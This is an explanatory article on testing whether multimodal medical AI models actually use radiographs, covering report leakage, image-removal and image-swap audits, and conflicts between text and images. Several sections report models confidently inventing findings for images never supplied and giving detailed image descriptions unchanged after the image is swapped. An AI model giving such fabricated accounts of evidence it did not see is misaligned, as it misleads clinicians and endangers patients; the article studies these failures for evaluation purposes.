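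Readable reports improved scores by about 6% on average, but that average includes many patients whose diagnosis hardly depended on imaging. In one of the paper's examples, blood tests were enough to diagnose acute hepatitis B. For a patient with a collapsed lung, the report could determine whether the diagnosis was right. The doctors' notes may also have mentioned what the scans showed, so models without a readable report may still have had some of the radiologist's findings.

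An unreadable report is also different from no report, because a model might invent the contents of a blurred page. In limited further tests with blurred reports and no scans, some models did make up diagnoses. The researchers did not run the cases with readable reports and no images, so the experiment does not show how much the images contributed. It does show that most of these models, which date from 2025, could not recover from the images all the information that the readable reports had provided.

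### Why a report gives the answer away

In some tests the report has an unfair advantage because it already contains the answer. Shahid and Iqbal (2026) measured this effect in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*. They used 15,000 chest radiograph examinations with two images each and trained small classifiers to predict five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lung.

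Their main measure was the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the finding than to one who does not, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(score with finding > score without) + ½ P(scores equal)

Suppose two patients with fluid receive scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it receive 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Matching each patient with fluid to each patient without it makes six pairs. The patient with fluid has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, AUROC does not depend on where the hospital sets the threshold for a positive result. Shahid and Iqbal averaged the AUROC over the five findings.

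| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One image | 0.643 |
| Two images | 0.694 |
| Reason for the examination | 0.749 |
| Two images and the reason | 0.780 |
| Radiologist's report | 0.979 |
| Radiologist's report and two images | 0.953 |

As with the MIMIC-CXR labels, software had extracted the correct answers from the radiologists' reports, so a classifier given the same reports only had to do what the software did. The AUROC of 0.979 from the reports therefore doesn't measure diagnostic skill. Deleting the names of the findings barely lowered the score. Even after the researchers also removed synonyms and descriptive phrases, the AUROC was 0.973, because the remaining text still described locations, severity and changes since the last examination.

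A doctor writes the reason for the examination before anyone has looked at the images, whereas a radiologist writes the report after interpreting them. For diagnosis before the report is available, the fair comparison is therefore between the first four rows of the table. In those rows, the reason for the examination gave better results than two images, and combining them gave the best results.

Adding the images to the report lowered the score by 0.026, and the classifier may have learned chance patterns from the images that did not hold for new patients. It had to learn how much weight to give each input from about 12,000 examinations, and the two images supplied 2,048 numbers per examination, compared with 768 from the report. A version with a gate, a component that learns how much of each input to let through, recovered most of the loss and reached 0.972.

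This result is weak evidence of how well a current vision-language model would combine the report and the image. The researchers used an image encoder trained on everyday photographs and did not adapt it to radiographs. They describe the drop in accuracy as interference between the inputs in this set-up and do not claim that images carry harmful information. Still, adding an image to a good report may lower accuracy, so the hospital has to test the combination.

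### Images added to the patient's history

Images helped all ten models that Wang (2026) tested in *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*. The benchmark, RadM-Bench, has 360 published teaching cases in English and 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. The models, which included GPT-4o, o3 and the small MedGemma, listed five possible diagnoses for each case, first from the history alone and then from the history and images that a radiologist had selected.

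Two radiologists rated each diagnosis from 0 to 3 for completeness without knowing which model had produced it. The benchmark multiplies each rating by a weight for the diagnosis's position in the list, from 1.0 for first to 0.2 for fifth, and keeps the highest product. For example, a partly specific diagnosis rated 2 scores 1.6 if it is listed second.

Adding the selected images raised the average score of each of the ten models, by 19.8% to 139.2%. o3 gained the most, rising from 0.48 to 1.14 on the teaching cases, but it rose from 0.59 to 0.79 on the routine cases. The teaching cases had been online for years, so some models may have been trained on them, and the smaller gain is probably a better estimate of the gain in hospital use. For six of the stronger models, Wang also counted how many routine cases changed score when the images were added. The score rose in 20% to 28% of cases and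 fell in 4% to 12%.

These findings are consistent with the losses in the other studies, because Wang compared models' performance with images to their performance without any imaging information, and no model in the benchmark received a radiologist's report. The models could therefore gain from the images while extracting far less from them than a radiologist would. Even with images, no model averaged above 1.5 out of 3.

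A radiologist had also done part of the work by choosing the slices and setting the contrast to make the disease visible. When the models instead received whole CT or MRI series from the routine cases, most did worse. At the higher of two sampling rates, all eight models that could process the series scored 5% to 31% lower than with the selected images. Most still scored higher than with the patient's history alone.

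A plain chest radiograph is only one or two images, so the woman's case involves no such selection. But only eight of the 720 cases used radiographs alone, and the models tested are now old. The accuracy of newer models also varies greatly with the source of the cases. *CaseScope* (2026), a test of diagnosis from tissue samples, reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the exact diagnosis in 60.6% of one set of cases and 37.8% of another. The hospital therefore needs results from its own patients.

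### Choosing the comparison

The right comparison depends on what the doctors would have if the hospital did not introduce the new model.

| Planned use | Current input | New input |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the radiologist's report | History and report | History and image |
| Suggest diagnoses until the report arrives | History | History and image |
| Add the image to the report | History and report | History, report and image |

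A vendor that wants to replace the report may present evidence from the second comparison, which is much easier to pass. To see the difference, the hospital can run the new model on the same patients with the history alone, with the history and image, and with the history and report. If A is the share of patients whose correct diagnosis appears in the list, the image recovers this share of the report's benefit:

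(A with image − A with history alone) / (A with report − A with history alone)

Suppose the model's accuracy is 60% with the history alone, 66% with the image and 80% with the report. The image adds 6 points over the history, which could justify using the model overnight while a report is pending. But that is only 30% of the 20 points the report adds, and replacing the report with the image would lower accuracy by 14 points. This percentage is unreliable when the report itself adds little, so the hospital should then look at the separate accuracies.

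The reference standard should not come from the report in any of these tests. For the breathless patients, an ultrasound scan of the heart can help confirm heart failure, and a CT scan can confirm a clot in the lung. If the discharge diagnosis is the only standard available, a panel should check whether it was based on the radiologist's reading, because a diagnosis based on that reading favours the report even when the radiologist was wrong. The model should also receive the images as it would in daily use, without a radiologist choosing the best ones first.

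For the third use, there is little evidence that an image improves on a report. *LLM-Bootstrapped Targeted Finding Guidance for Factual MLLM-based Medical Report Generation* (2026) provides some. A model wrote better reports on chest radiographs from a tuberculosis collection when it was given the image and a correct list of findings than when it was given the list alone. The paper attributes the improvement to spatial detail missing from the list. A radiologist's full report usually includes the location of a finding, so the image has less to add.

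The model may also make little use of the image when it has a report. *ModaLens* (2026) tested MedGemma 27B on 3,199 chest radiograph cases by swapping each image for one from another examination, usually of the same patient. The swap changed 20.9% of the model's answers without a report but only 4.3% with one. Relying on the report may be reasonable if it already answers the question, but a model that does so would rarely catch what the radiologist missed. The hospital should therefore count the patients whose diagnosis the added image corrects and those whose diagnosis it makes wrong, and separately test what the model does when the report and image conflict.

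## Testing whether the model uses the image

An accurate diagnosis does not show that the model used the radiograph. For the 76-year-old woman, the history alone could have led the new model to report an enlarged heart and rank heart failure first. If so, the model could miss a collapsed lung on the radiograph of the next patient whose history also suggests heart failure.

The model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether it used the image either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a vision-language model that gave the same answer about a radiology image, and the same detailed description of the image's features, when the correct image was replaced with a shuffled one. Another version of the model, trained with images, made claims about visible features in 64% to 83% of its answers on four benchmarks. For 48% to 70% of those claims, the model's answer stayed the same when the image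 changed.

Testers have to change the image and see whether the model's answer changes. They can remove the image or swap it for another patient's.

### Removing the image

If a model depends on the image, it should point out when the image is missing. To count mirages, Asadi and colleagues assembled 200 questions about images they never supplied. The set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, from chest radiographs and skin lesions to birds and car number plates. They sent the questions, with no other instructions, to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

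The mirage rate is the share of answers that give no sign of the problem:

mirage rate = 100% − share of answers that mention the missing image or express uncertainty

Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had an average mirage rate above 60%. When the researchers added a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most of the rates rose to between 90% and 100%. The researchers used GPT-5 to classify the answers but did not instruct it to check whether an answer described an image, so a vague but confident reply would also count as a mirage.

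Many replies were specific. Asked about a chest radiograph, GPT-5 wrote a structured report describing a normal heart and clear lungs. Gemini 2.5 Pro described small bleeds and fatty deposits in a retina. When two models received the same question about a microscope slide, one identified kidney and the other identified heart muscle.

Invented images also tended to show disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing image, including a chest radiograph, a heart tracing and a photograph of a mole. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single results, but the diseases together outnumbered them and included some that need urgent attention, such as heart attacks and melanoma. A failed upload could therefore cause a false alarm, or falsely reassure the doctor if the model produces a normal report, as GPT-5 did.

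A vendor's demonstration may not reveal how often a model fails to detect a missing image. The companies' chat applications detected missing images more often than the same models did through an API, the interface that other software uses. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt removed the applications' advantage. Hospital software would normally use an API and might add such a line automatically, even when the file has failed to load. All these models now have successors, but a newer model is not necessarily safer, since some of the newest versions in the study had higher mirage rates than older ones.

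### How much accuracy remains without images

The mirage score measures how much of a model's benchmark accuracy survives when testers withhold the images:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

GPT-5.1 correctly answered 877 of the 2,000 questions (43.85%) in MedXpertQA-MM, a set of difficult medical questions with images, without receiving any of the images. With the images it scored 65.5%, so its mirage score, the share of its accuracy that it kept without them, is 43.85 / 65.5, or 66.9%. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

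Part of any mirage score comes from lucky guesses. MedXpertQA-MM has five options per question, so random guessing would give 20%. Subtracting 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's scores leaves 23.85 and 45.5, a ratio of 52%. Guessing matters more on yes-or-no questions, such as those in the medical benchmark VQA-RAD. A model that scored 75% with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%.

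Asadi and colleagues also state that, on every benchmark, each model's score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Their own counts do not fully support this. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 758 of the MedXpertQA-MM questions (37.9%) without images and scored 77.8% with them, so the images added 39.9 points, slightly more than the text alone provided. The counts may come from a separate run, but they suggest that a stronger model can gain a good deal from the image even when its mirage score is high.

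Some benchmarks contain patterns in their questions that allow a model to answer without the images. Asadi and colleagues showed this with *ReXVQA* (2025), a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest radiograph studies. They trained a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of the benchmark's training questions, without the images. On a held-out test, it scored higher than every multimodal model in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

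The radiologists in that comparison were probably the three residents in the original *ReXVQA* study, who answered questions on 200 cases. The best resident scored 77.27%, and MedGemma scored 83.84%. The residents had not practised on thousands of similar questions, so the text-only model's higher score shows how much a model can gain from patterns in the benchmark, not that it has any skill in radiology. MedGemma's higher score is therefore also weak evidence that it interprets radiographs better than a resident.

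Telling a model that the image is missing can lower its accuracy. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. They suggest that a model behaving as if it had an image picks up hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. The added instruction also asked for a written reason, which could also explain the drop. Either way, testing only with this instruction may underestimate how many questions the model can answer from text.

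### Clues in the question and the answer options

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of these clues by withholding different parts of the input. They tested 13 configurations of openly available models on medical multiple-choice questions from six collections.

| Input | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Question, options and image | 62.63 |
| Question and options | 53.96 |
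| Image and options | 43.84 |
| Options only | 29.71 |

The image added only 8.7 points to a model's score when the model already had the question and the options, but 14.1 points when it had the options alone, so some of the information in the image was also in the question. Even with only the options, the model scored above the roughly 20% expected from random guessing.

In 306 questions, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, which gave models one clue to the answer. When the researchers edited the options to remove this difference, accuracy fell by 6.58 points, and models chose the edited wrong options 9.47 points more often.

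A good diagnostic system can score well without images. A doctor who had heard about the woman's swollen ankles would suspect heart failure before looking at her radiograph, and the system should do the same. Wang and colleagues treat clinical context as a shortcut only when it bypasses the skill that a question is supposed to test. The history is legitimate evidence for answering "What is the most likely diagnosis?", but it is a shortcut for answering "Does this radiograph show an enlarged heart?", which is meant to test whether the model can read the image.

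Researchers can filter out questions that models answer correctly from the text alone, but scores on the remaining questions need careful interpretation. From three of the six collections, Wang and colleagues built a set of 1,000 questions on which models scored 5.21% without images. That is well below random guessing, presumably because the filter also removed questions the models had guessed correctly and kept those whose wording suggests a wrong answer. When given the image, question and answer options, the models scored 26.59%, slightly less than the 28.47% they scored without the question.

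Asadi and colleagues' own filter has the same side effect. It deletes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image, which was about three-quarters of the questions in three benchmarks. After filtering, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images on the microscopy questions fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, again below the 20% expected from guessing. The filtered set can help compare the models used to build it, as its developers intend, but it is a poor measure of how often a model would be right about ordinary patients.

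### Blank, wrong and degraded images

Developers can train a model to decline when it lacks evidence. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested this on ten base models. Before the training, the models answered between 45% and 88% of questions with invalid images, including blank or unrelated ones. Afterwards, they answered between 3% and 18%. They no longer answered when the image was blank, and the remaining errors involved similar but incorrect images, such as another scan of the same body part. However, the training also made the models decline some questions with valid images.

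An image can also be too degraded to interpret. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) made images progressively worse and recorded when MedGemma stopped answering. The researchers began with 256 retinal photographs that the model had classified correctly. At the level of visual noise they treat as the breaking point, it still answered for 166 of them (64.8%). When the photographs were blurred instead, it declined to answer for 84% of them at the breaking point. On photographs of skin lesions, it essentially never declined. If the model rejects a blurred radiograph in one test, a hospital cannot assume that it will reject other kinds of bad image.

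Tests that remove or spoil an image give the model an input unlike those it normally receives, so the result may depend on the model's default answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by replacing every radiograph with the same picture of random noise or the same photograph of a cat. When asked whether a finding was present, three models that do use radiographs then either answered "No" or declined to answer. Their accuracy matched the share of answered questions for which "No" was correct.

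One of the three, Gemma-4-26B, declined 1,599 of the 1,852 questions shown with the cat, usually because "there is no chest". It also declined every question when given no image, whereas Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64.3% of its correct answers without one. These results help show what happens after a failed upload, but they don't show how a model uses an ordinary radiograph.

### Swapping one patient's radiograph for another's

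An image swap avoids much of this problem because the model still receives a real chest radiograph. Lotfinia and colleagues used swaps to audit eight open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run. Five were vision-language models, two were text-only controls that received only the question, and one was a vision-only system that received only the image. The vision-only system combined RAD-DINO, an image encoder trained on radiographs, with a simple classifier for each finding.

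The audit used 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 1,852 asked whether a named finding was present:

- 452 used radiographs on which a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding. The finding was present in every one.
- 1,400 used other MIMIC-CXR radiographs. The correct answer was "Yes" for 650 and "No" for 750.

The other 696 questions asked whether a sentence from a report described the radiograph accurately. In 576 of them, the sentence contained a deliberate error.

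For each question about a finding, the researchers kept the wording the same and twice replaced the radiograph with one from another patient. The correct answer for the new radiograph was the same in the same-label swap and the opposite in the opposite-label swap. They calculated three rates from the questions that a system had originally answered correctly.

The unrelated-image answer rate is the share of those answers that stay the same after the same-label swap. The opposite-label flip rate is the share that change after the opposite-label swap. A perfect reader would score 100% on both. The swap specificity premium combines them:

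premium = flip rate − (100 − unrelated-image answer rate)

The part in brackets is the share of answers that change even though the correct answer has not. Subtracting it prevents a model from raising its premium by changing answers at random. A perfect reader has a premium of 100, and a system that always gives the same answer to a question has a premium of 0.

Gemma-4-26B kept 77.7% of its correct answers after the same-label swap and changed 53.6% after the opposite-label swap. These rates give a premium of 53.6 − (100 − 77.7) = 31.3, but the published premium is 30.9 because Gemma sometimes declined to answer. The same-label rate covers the 1,189 questions it answered before and after that swap, the opposite-label rate covers 1,200, and the premium covers only the 1,180 it answered in all three conditions. Qwen3-VL-32B answered every question, and the same calculation gives its published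 premium exactly.

| System | Accuracy, all questions (%) | Balanced accuracy, image needed (%) | Kept after same-label swap (%) | Changed after opposite-label swap (%) | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 61.0 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 57.4 | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 48.9 | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
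| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma 27B, no image | 55.3 | 53.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, no image | 40.7 | 43.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RAD-DINO, image only | 72.2 | 66.0 | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |

RAD-DINO could answer only the questions about findings, so its accuracy scores cover fewer questions than the others.

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical vision-language model, answered "Yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its initially correct answers when a swap changed the correct answer and 13.6% when it did not, so its changes were almost unrelated to the finding. The other three vision-language models did use the image, as did RAD-DINO. When Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the swaps on 1,380 CheXpert questions from a different hospital, every system behaved the same way.

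### What a changed answer shows

Swapping each radiograph for one with the opposite label made all of Gemma's correct answers wrong, but Gemma still kept almost half of them. In those cases, it may not have used the new radiograph, or it may have used it and misread it. The swap alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

If a model recognised the presence and absence of each finding equally well, and its errors on different images were unrelated, the share of answers it kept after one swap would be about the same as the share it changed after the other. Gemma's rates differ by 24 points. A likely reason is that the name of the finding biases its answers towards "Yes" or "No", whatever the radiograph shows.

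Results for individual findings fit this explanation. After the opposite-label swap, the four systems that used the image changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Three of the four changed only 2% to 6% of their correct answers about atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). An average over many findings could therefore hide a finding for which the model hardly uses the image.

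A changed answer also doesn't prove that the model recognised the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacement radiographs only on whether that finding was present. Patients with fluid in the lungs may also have more tubes and wires, or have their radiographs taken in bed more often, and a model could respond to those differences. When they looked only at the 680 questions for which all three radiographs had the same view, the premiums of the systems that used the image were still positive, at 16.1 to 33.5, but matching the view doesn't remove differences in tubes or other diseases.

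Editing the original image is more precise, because everything except the finding can stay the same. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) used this approach and found what its title states. The paper also points out that testers who never change the image cannot tell whether a correct "No" was based on it.

### How a text-only model scored 91.8%

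On the 452 questions with marked findings, MedGemma 27B scored 91.8% without receiving a single radiograph. It was 4.5 points more accurate than Gemma-4-26B, which did receive them. (Lotfinia and colleagues label this control "text", but it is the multimodal version of MedGemma 27B, run without images.)

This happened because every one of those radiographs contained the finding named in the question, so always answering "Yes" would have scored 100%. The control answered "Yes" to 92.6% of all questions about findings. On the 1,400 questions whose correct answers were a mix of "Yes" and "No", it scored 46.4%, less than the 53.6% it would have scored by always answering "No".

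On the full set of 2,548 questions, the control's accuracy was 55.3%, higher than Mistral's or LLaVA-Med's. This figure excludes questions that the control did not answer, mostly because it output a request for the image instead. Counting those questions as wrong would lower its accuracy to 49.8%.

Text-only controls are most useful for setting a baseline. Lotfinia and colleagues selected the 1,976 questions whose answer depended on the radiograph and compared each vision-language model's balanced accuracy with that of a text-only control. On the questions that both the model and the control answered, Gemma beat the control by 10.4 points, Qwen by 7.7 and MedGemma-1.5-4B by 4.6. The images helped all three models, but much less than the models' overall accuracy might suggest.

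### Covering the marked region

In a further test, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region that radiologists had boxed and counted how many correct answers changed. A black rectangle might disturb a model wherever it appears, so they also covered an area of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirrored position on the other side of the chest and otherwise in a corner of the image.

Covering the marked region changed 29.8% of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 9.6% for covering the matched position and 3.0% for covering a corner. Gemma therefore depended on the marked region more than on other parts of the image, but most of its correct answers stayed the same when that region was covered. The corresponding share of changed answers was 33.5% for MedGemma-1.5-4B, 17.5% for Qwen and 6.3% for RAD-DINO, the most accurate system in the audit.

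If few correct answers change when a box covers the finding, the result is hard to interpret because the rest of the radiograph may still contain enough evidence. For example, fluid in the lungs often affects both sides, while a box covers only one area. Two radiologists checked 120 of the boxes and judged that only 58 and 47 of them, respectively, covered the main location of the finding. Radiologists also differed in how much they needed the covered region. When they answered questions about the same covered images, one changed 38.4% of their correct answers and another changed 13.3%. The rates for three vision-language models fell between these, at 20.5% to 27.7%.

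Gemma and Qwen were less confident, on average, in correct answers that depended on the marked region than in those that did not. Lotfinia and colleagues calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No". Gemma's confidence averaged 97.9% for correct answers that changed when the region was covered and 99.7% for those that did not. Qwen's averages were 82.3% and 93.5%. The researchers did not test these differences statistically, and the reason may simply be that covering part of an image more easily changes an answer that was already borderline. Even so, a doctor who trusted only the most confident answers would not be selecting those most clearly linked to the radiologist's evidence.

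### Radiologists on the same questions

Two radiologists answered questions about 200 radiographs, half of which showed the finding named in the question. They were right in 86.0% and 82.0% of cases, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The systems that used the image found most of the abnormalities, but they reported the finding in 40% to 49% of the radiographs without it. In an emergency department, such errors could lead to unnecessary scans for many patients.

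The comparison favoured the radiologists in one respect, because they viewed images of 512 by 512 pixels and the systems received images of 224 by 224. Both sizes are much coarser than a hospital's original radiographs.

A second set shows that the choice of cases can reverse the result. All 80 radiographs contained the finding, and the researchers had deliberately included many that the models got wrong. Three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%. The text-only control scored 83.8%, and LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering "Yes" every time. A vendor's claim that its model outperforms radiologists therefore means little unless the test includes enough patients without the finding.

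### How far the audit applies to other systems

Lotfinia and colleagues did not test closed models, such as those in the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, because their confidence analysis needed access to word probabilities. The audit therefore cannot show whether the strongest current models use radiographs better than the models tested. But the swaps need only the model's answers, so a hospital can run them on any system it can query.

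The small images may also have limited the models' performance. MedGemma's usual input has 16 times as many pixels as the images it received in the audit. The researchers repeated part of the masking test, but not the swaps, at 512 by 512 pixels, and the three models they compared stayed in the same order. Errors in the report-derived labels would also lower every system's premium.

The questions were also much narrower than the hospital's task. Each one named a finding and required a one-word answer, whereas a diagnostic system has to identify findings without prompting and weigh them against the patient's history. A model that passes the swap test could still leave an enlarged heart out of a ranked diagnosis. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because if a model's answer to even a direct question about the heart does not depend on the radiograph, there is little reason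 to trust its unprompted descriptions.

### A minimum set of tests for the hospital

For the removal test, staff can send the records of past breathless patients through the complete pipeline without the radiograph file, leaving everything else unchanged, including any automatic text saying that an image is attached. They should ask the model to list the radiograph's findings as well as possible diagnoses, because a list of diagnoses can look reasonable with or without an image. Any description of the missing radiograph counts as a failure, even if it is correct.

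As in the refusal test, 300 runs without a failure would put the true failure rate below about 1%. Staff can then try smaller numbers of blank images, badly degraded radiographs and images of another body part. If the model describes any missing image, the hospital should not rely on prompt instructions to prevent this. Ordinary software can confirm that a readable file has arrived before the model runs. Asadi and colleagues also propose comparing answers with and without the image, and the section on pipelines covers this check.

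Testing for patients who have no radiograph requires a separate run in which the prompt states that there is none. GPT-5.1 scored lower when the prompt stated that the image was missing, which suggests that diagnostic accuracy for these patients may differ from accuracy when an image fails to reach the model and the prompt doesn't mention it.

For the swap test, the hospital could start with one finding, an enlarged heart, and choose 200 past radiographs, 100 with the finding and 100 without. Radiologists should check the labels. The model answers "Is the heart enlarged?" three times for each patient, using the patient's own radiograph, another patient's with the same label and another patient's with the opposite label, for 600 answers in all. The replacements should have the same view as the original and, where possible, similar tubes and devices. Since half of the original radiographs show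 an enlarged heart, a text-only control that always gave the same answer would score 50% on them.

Suppose the model answers 160 of the original questions correctly. It keeps 136 of those answers after the same-label swap (85%) and changes 112 after the opposite-label swap (70%). Its premium is 70 − 15 = 55. If k and f are the two rates written as fractions and n is the number of originally correct answers, an approximate 95% range is

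100 × (k + f − 1) ± 196 × √[k(1 − k)/n + f(1 − f)/n]

Here the range is 55 ± 9, or 46 to 64. The formula assumes that the results of the two swaps are independent, which is close enough for a first test. A sample of 200 radiographs is therefore enough to distinguish a useful model from one that ignores the image, but not to distinguish two models with similar premiums.

None of these studies sets a pass mark. The two radiologists, who were 86% and 82% accurate, would have premiums of about 72 and 64 if they did equally well on swapped radiographs. A model meant to replace the radiologist's report should have a premium close to that of the hospital's own radiologists on the same images. If the model will only suggest diagnoses until the report arrives, a lower premium may be acceptable, but the whole range should lie above zero. The hospital should repeat the test for fluid around the lung,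 pneumonia and collapsed lung, and ignore the model's statements about any finding for which it fails.

Staff who have time can make the test harder by choosing replacement images that look like the original. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) uses software to find images that closely resemble the original but have a different correct answer, and compares them with blank, rearranged and missing images under the same prompt. In an earlier test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in multiple-choice questions with one that fitted a different option.

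The prompt should leave out the patient's history in all of these swaps. If the woman's history stayed in while her radiograph was replaced with one from someone with a normal heart, the text and image would disagree. An unchanged answer might then mean that the model had taken the new image into account but given the history more weight.

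## Testing what happens when the text and the image disagree

In daily use, the new model will receive the patient's history, earlier reports and the radiograph together, and some of the text will be wrong. Suppose a clerk files another patient's report under the 76-year-old woman's name. The report describes a normal heart and clear lungs, while her radiograph shows an enlarged heart and fluid around the left lung. The model could follow the radiograph, follow the report or point out that they disagree. Ordinary accuracy tests do not show which it would do, because in most records the text and the image support the same answer.

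### Counting the correct answers that become wrong

Testers run each case twice, first with the original text and image, then with one of them altered and the other unchanged. The negative flip rate is the share of correct answers that the alteration turns into wrong ones:

negative flip rate = answers right before and wrong after / answers right before

Suppose the hospital asks "Is the heart enlarged?" about 200 patients, and the model answers 160 correctly. Staff then replace each report with one that states the opposite. Of the 160 correct answers, 56 become wrong, so the negative flip rate is 56/160, or 35%, with a 95% range of about 28% to 42%. Four of the 40 originally wrong answers become right. Accuracy therefore falls 26 points, from 80% to 54%, which understates how often the false report overturned a correct answer. Staff should also repeat some cases unchanged, because a model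 may change a few answers by chance.

### Changing the text and changing the radiograph

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 1,000 chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR. Half were normal, and half showed exactly one of five findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lung. Eight models classified each radiograph as normal or abnormal. The researchers then replaced either the text or the radiograph with that of a patient with the opposite label, but kept the original patient's label as the correct answer in both cases.

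| Model | Text and image (% correct) | Text only | Image only | Opposite text | Opposite image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83 | 83 | 67 | 18 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 83 | 68 | 17 | 82 |
| Qwen2-VL | 81 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78 | 78 | 50 | 20 | 78 |

Medical training helped only a little. The small MedGemma scored 76% with matching inputs, 28% with opposite text and 72% with an opposite image.

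Across the eight models, the published negative flip rates were 0.313 to 0.660 for altered text and 0.020 to 0.155 for altered radiographs. The low rates for radiographs are not reassuring, because the answer key was still based on the original patient, and a model that based its answer on the new radiograph would have been marked wrong. A rate of 0.020 means the model kept 98% of its correct answers even though the radiograph now had the opposite label.

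The rates for altered text may be too low. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 65 points from 83%, so at least 78% (65/83) of its correct answers must have become wrong, but the published rate is 61.9%. The researchers may have divided by all cases instead of the initially correct ones, or combined the results differently.

The radiograph had almost no effect on the models' answers when text was present. A model that ignored the radiograph and answered correctly from the text 83% of the time would score about 17% if every text were swapped for one from a patient with the opposite label. GPT-5 scored 18% and Gemini 3 Pro 17%. Both could get some information from the radiograph, since they scored 67% and 68% from the image alone. Telling the models to give the image priority made no meaningful difference.

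The test favoured the text in one way, because software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. It also required a yes-or-no answer, so a model could not point out the conflict. The successors to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro may behave differently.

When misleading context changes a model's answer, the new answer seems more likely to match the misleading label if the context is text rather than an image. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) added reliable or misleading context to 240 chest radiograph cases. Among answers that switched, 74.6% matched the misleading label when the context was text, compared with 17.6% when it was visual, such as an earlier radiograph.

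Old reports reduced accuracy less when the current report was correct. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five invented reports dated three to twelve months earlier. Four were about other parts of the body, and one was a chest radiograph report that contradicted the current findings. With all five, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%, but MedGemma 1.5's fell from 85% to 71%. The stronger models could evidently disregard old text when a current report agreed with the image. The woman's case would be harder if the old report were the only one available.

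### How much the image matters beside a report

In *ModaLens*, swapping the image changed far fewer of MedGemma 27B's answers when a report was present. The paper also measured accuracy with and without each input. The model answered 14 yes-or-no questions about each radiograph, 13 about particular findings and one about whether there was any acute finding.

| Input with the question | Balanced accuracy (%) |
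|---|---|
| Report only | 77.0 |
| Report and image | 71.7 |
| Image only | 66.5 |
| Neither | 50.0 |

Adding the image to the report raised sensitivity from 76.7% to 83.4% but lowered specificity from 77.3% to 60.1%, because the model answered "Yes" more often. The labels again came from the reports, so the lower specificity doesn't prove that the image misled the model.

For two findings, swapping the image changed more answers with the report than without it, which went against the overall pattern. For atelectasis, the rates were 6.8% with the report and 4.6% without. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, they were 11.0% and 1.4%. Without a report, the model answered "Yes" to nearly every question about these two findings, so a different image rarely changed the answer. For pneumonia, by contrast, the rates were 2.5% with the report and 33.2% without.

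Warning the model that the report might be wrong hardly helped. In a version of the test with one question per radiograph, swapping the image changed 1.2% of answers when the model had the report and 1.5% when it was also given the warning, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the report, swapping the image changed 18.3% of answers. When the researchers rewrote the report's sentences about a finding to say the opposite, the model's agreement with the original label fell from 93.1% to 4.3%.

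The image still had a small influence, which a test that records only the final answer would miss. In 32% of trials with a report, swapping the image changed the model's odds of "Yes" over "No" by a factor of more than 1.6, though fewer than 5% of answers changed.

### Referral notes that help and mislead

Tests with artificial conflicts do not measure how often real notes help or harm. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on skin photographs from 5,811 hospital consultations at Yale, 2,351 of which had a note from the referring clinician. Each model listed three possible diagnoses with and without the notes. With the notes, the share of lists containing the right diagnosis rose from 24.65% to 38.93% for GPT-4.1 and from 13.35% to 28.75% for the small MedGemma.

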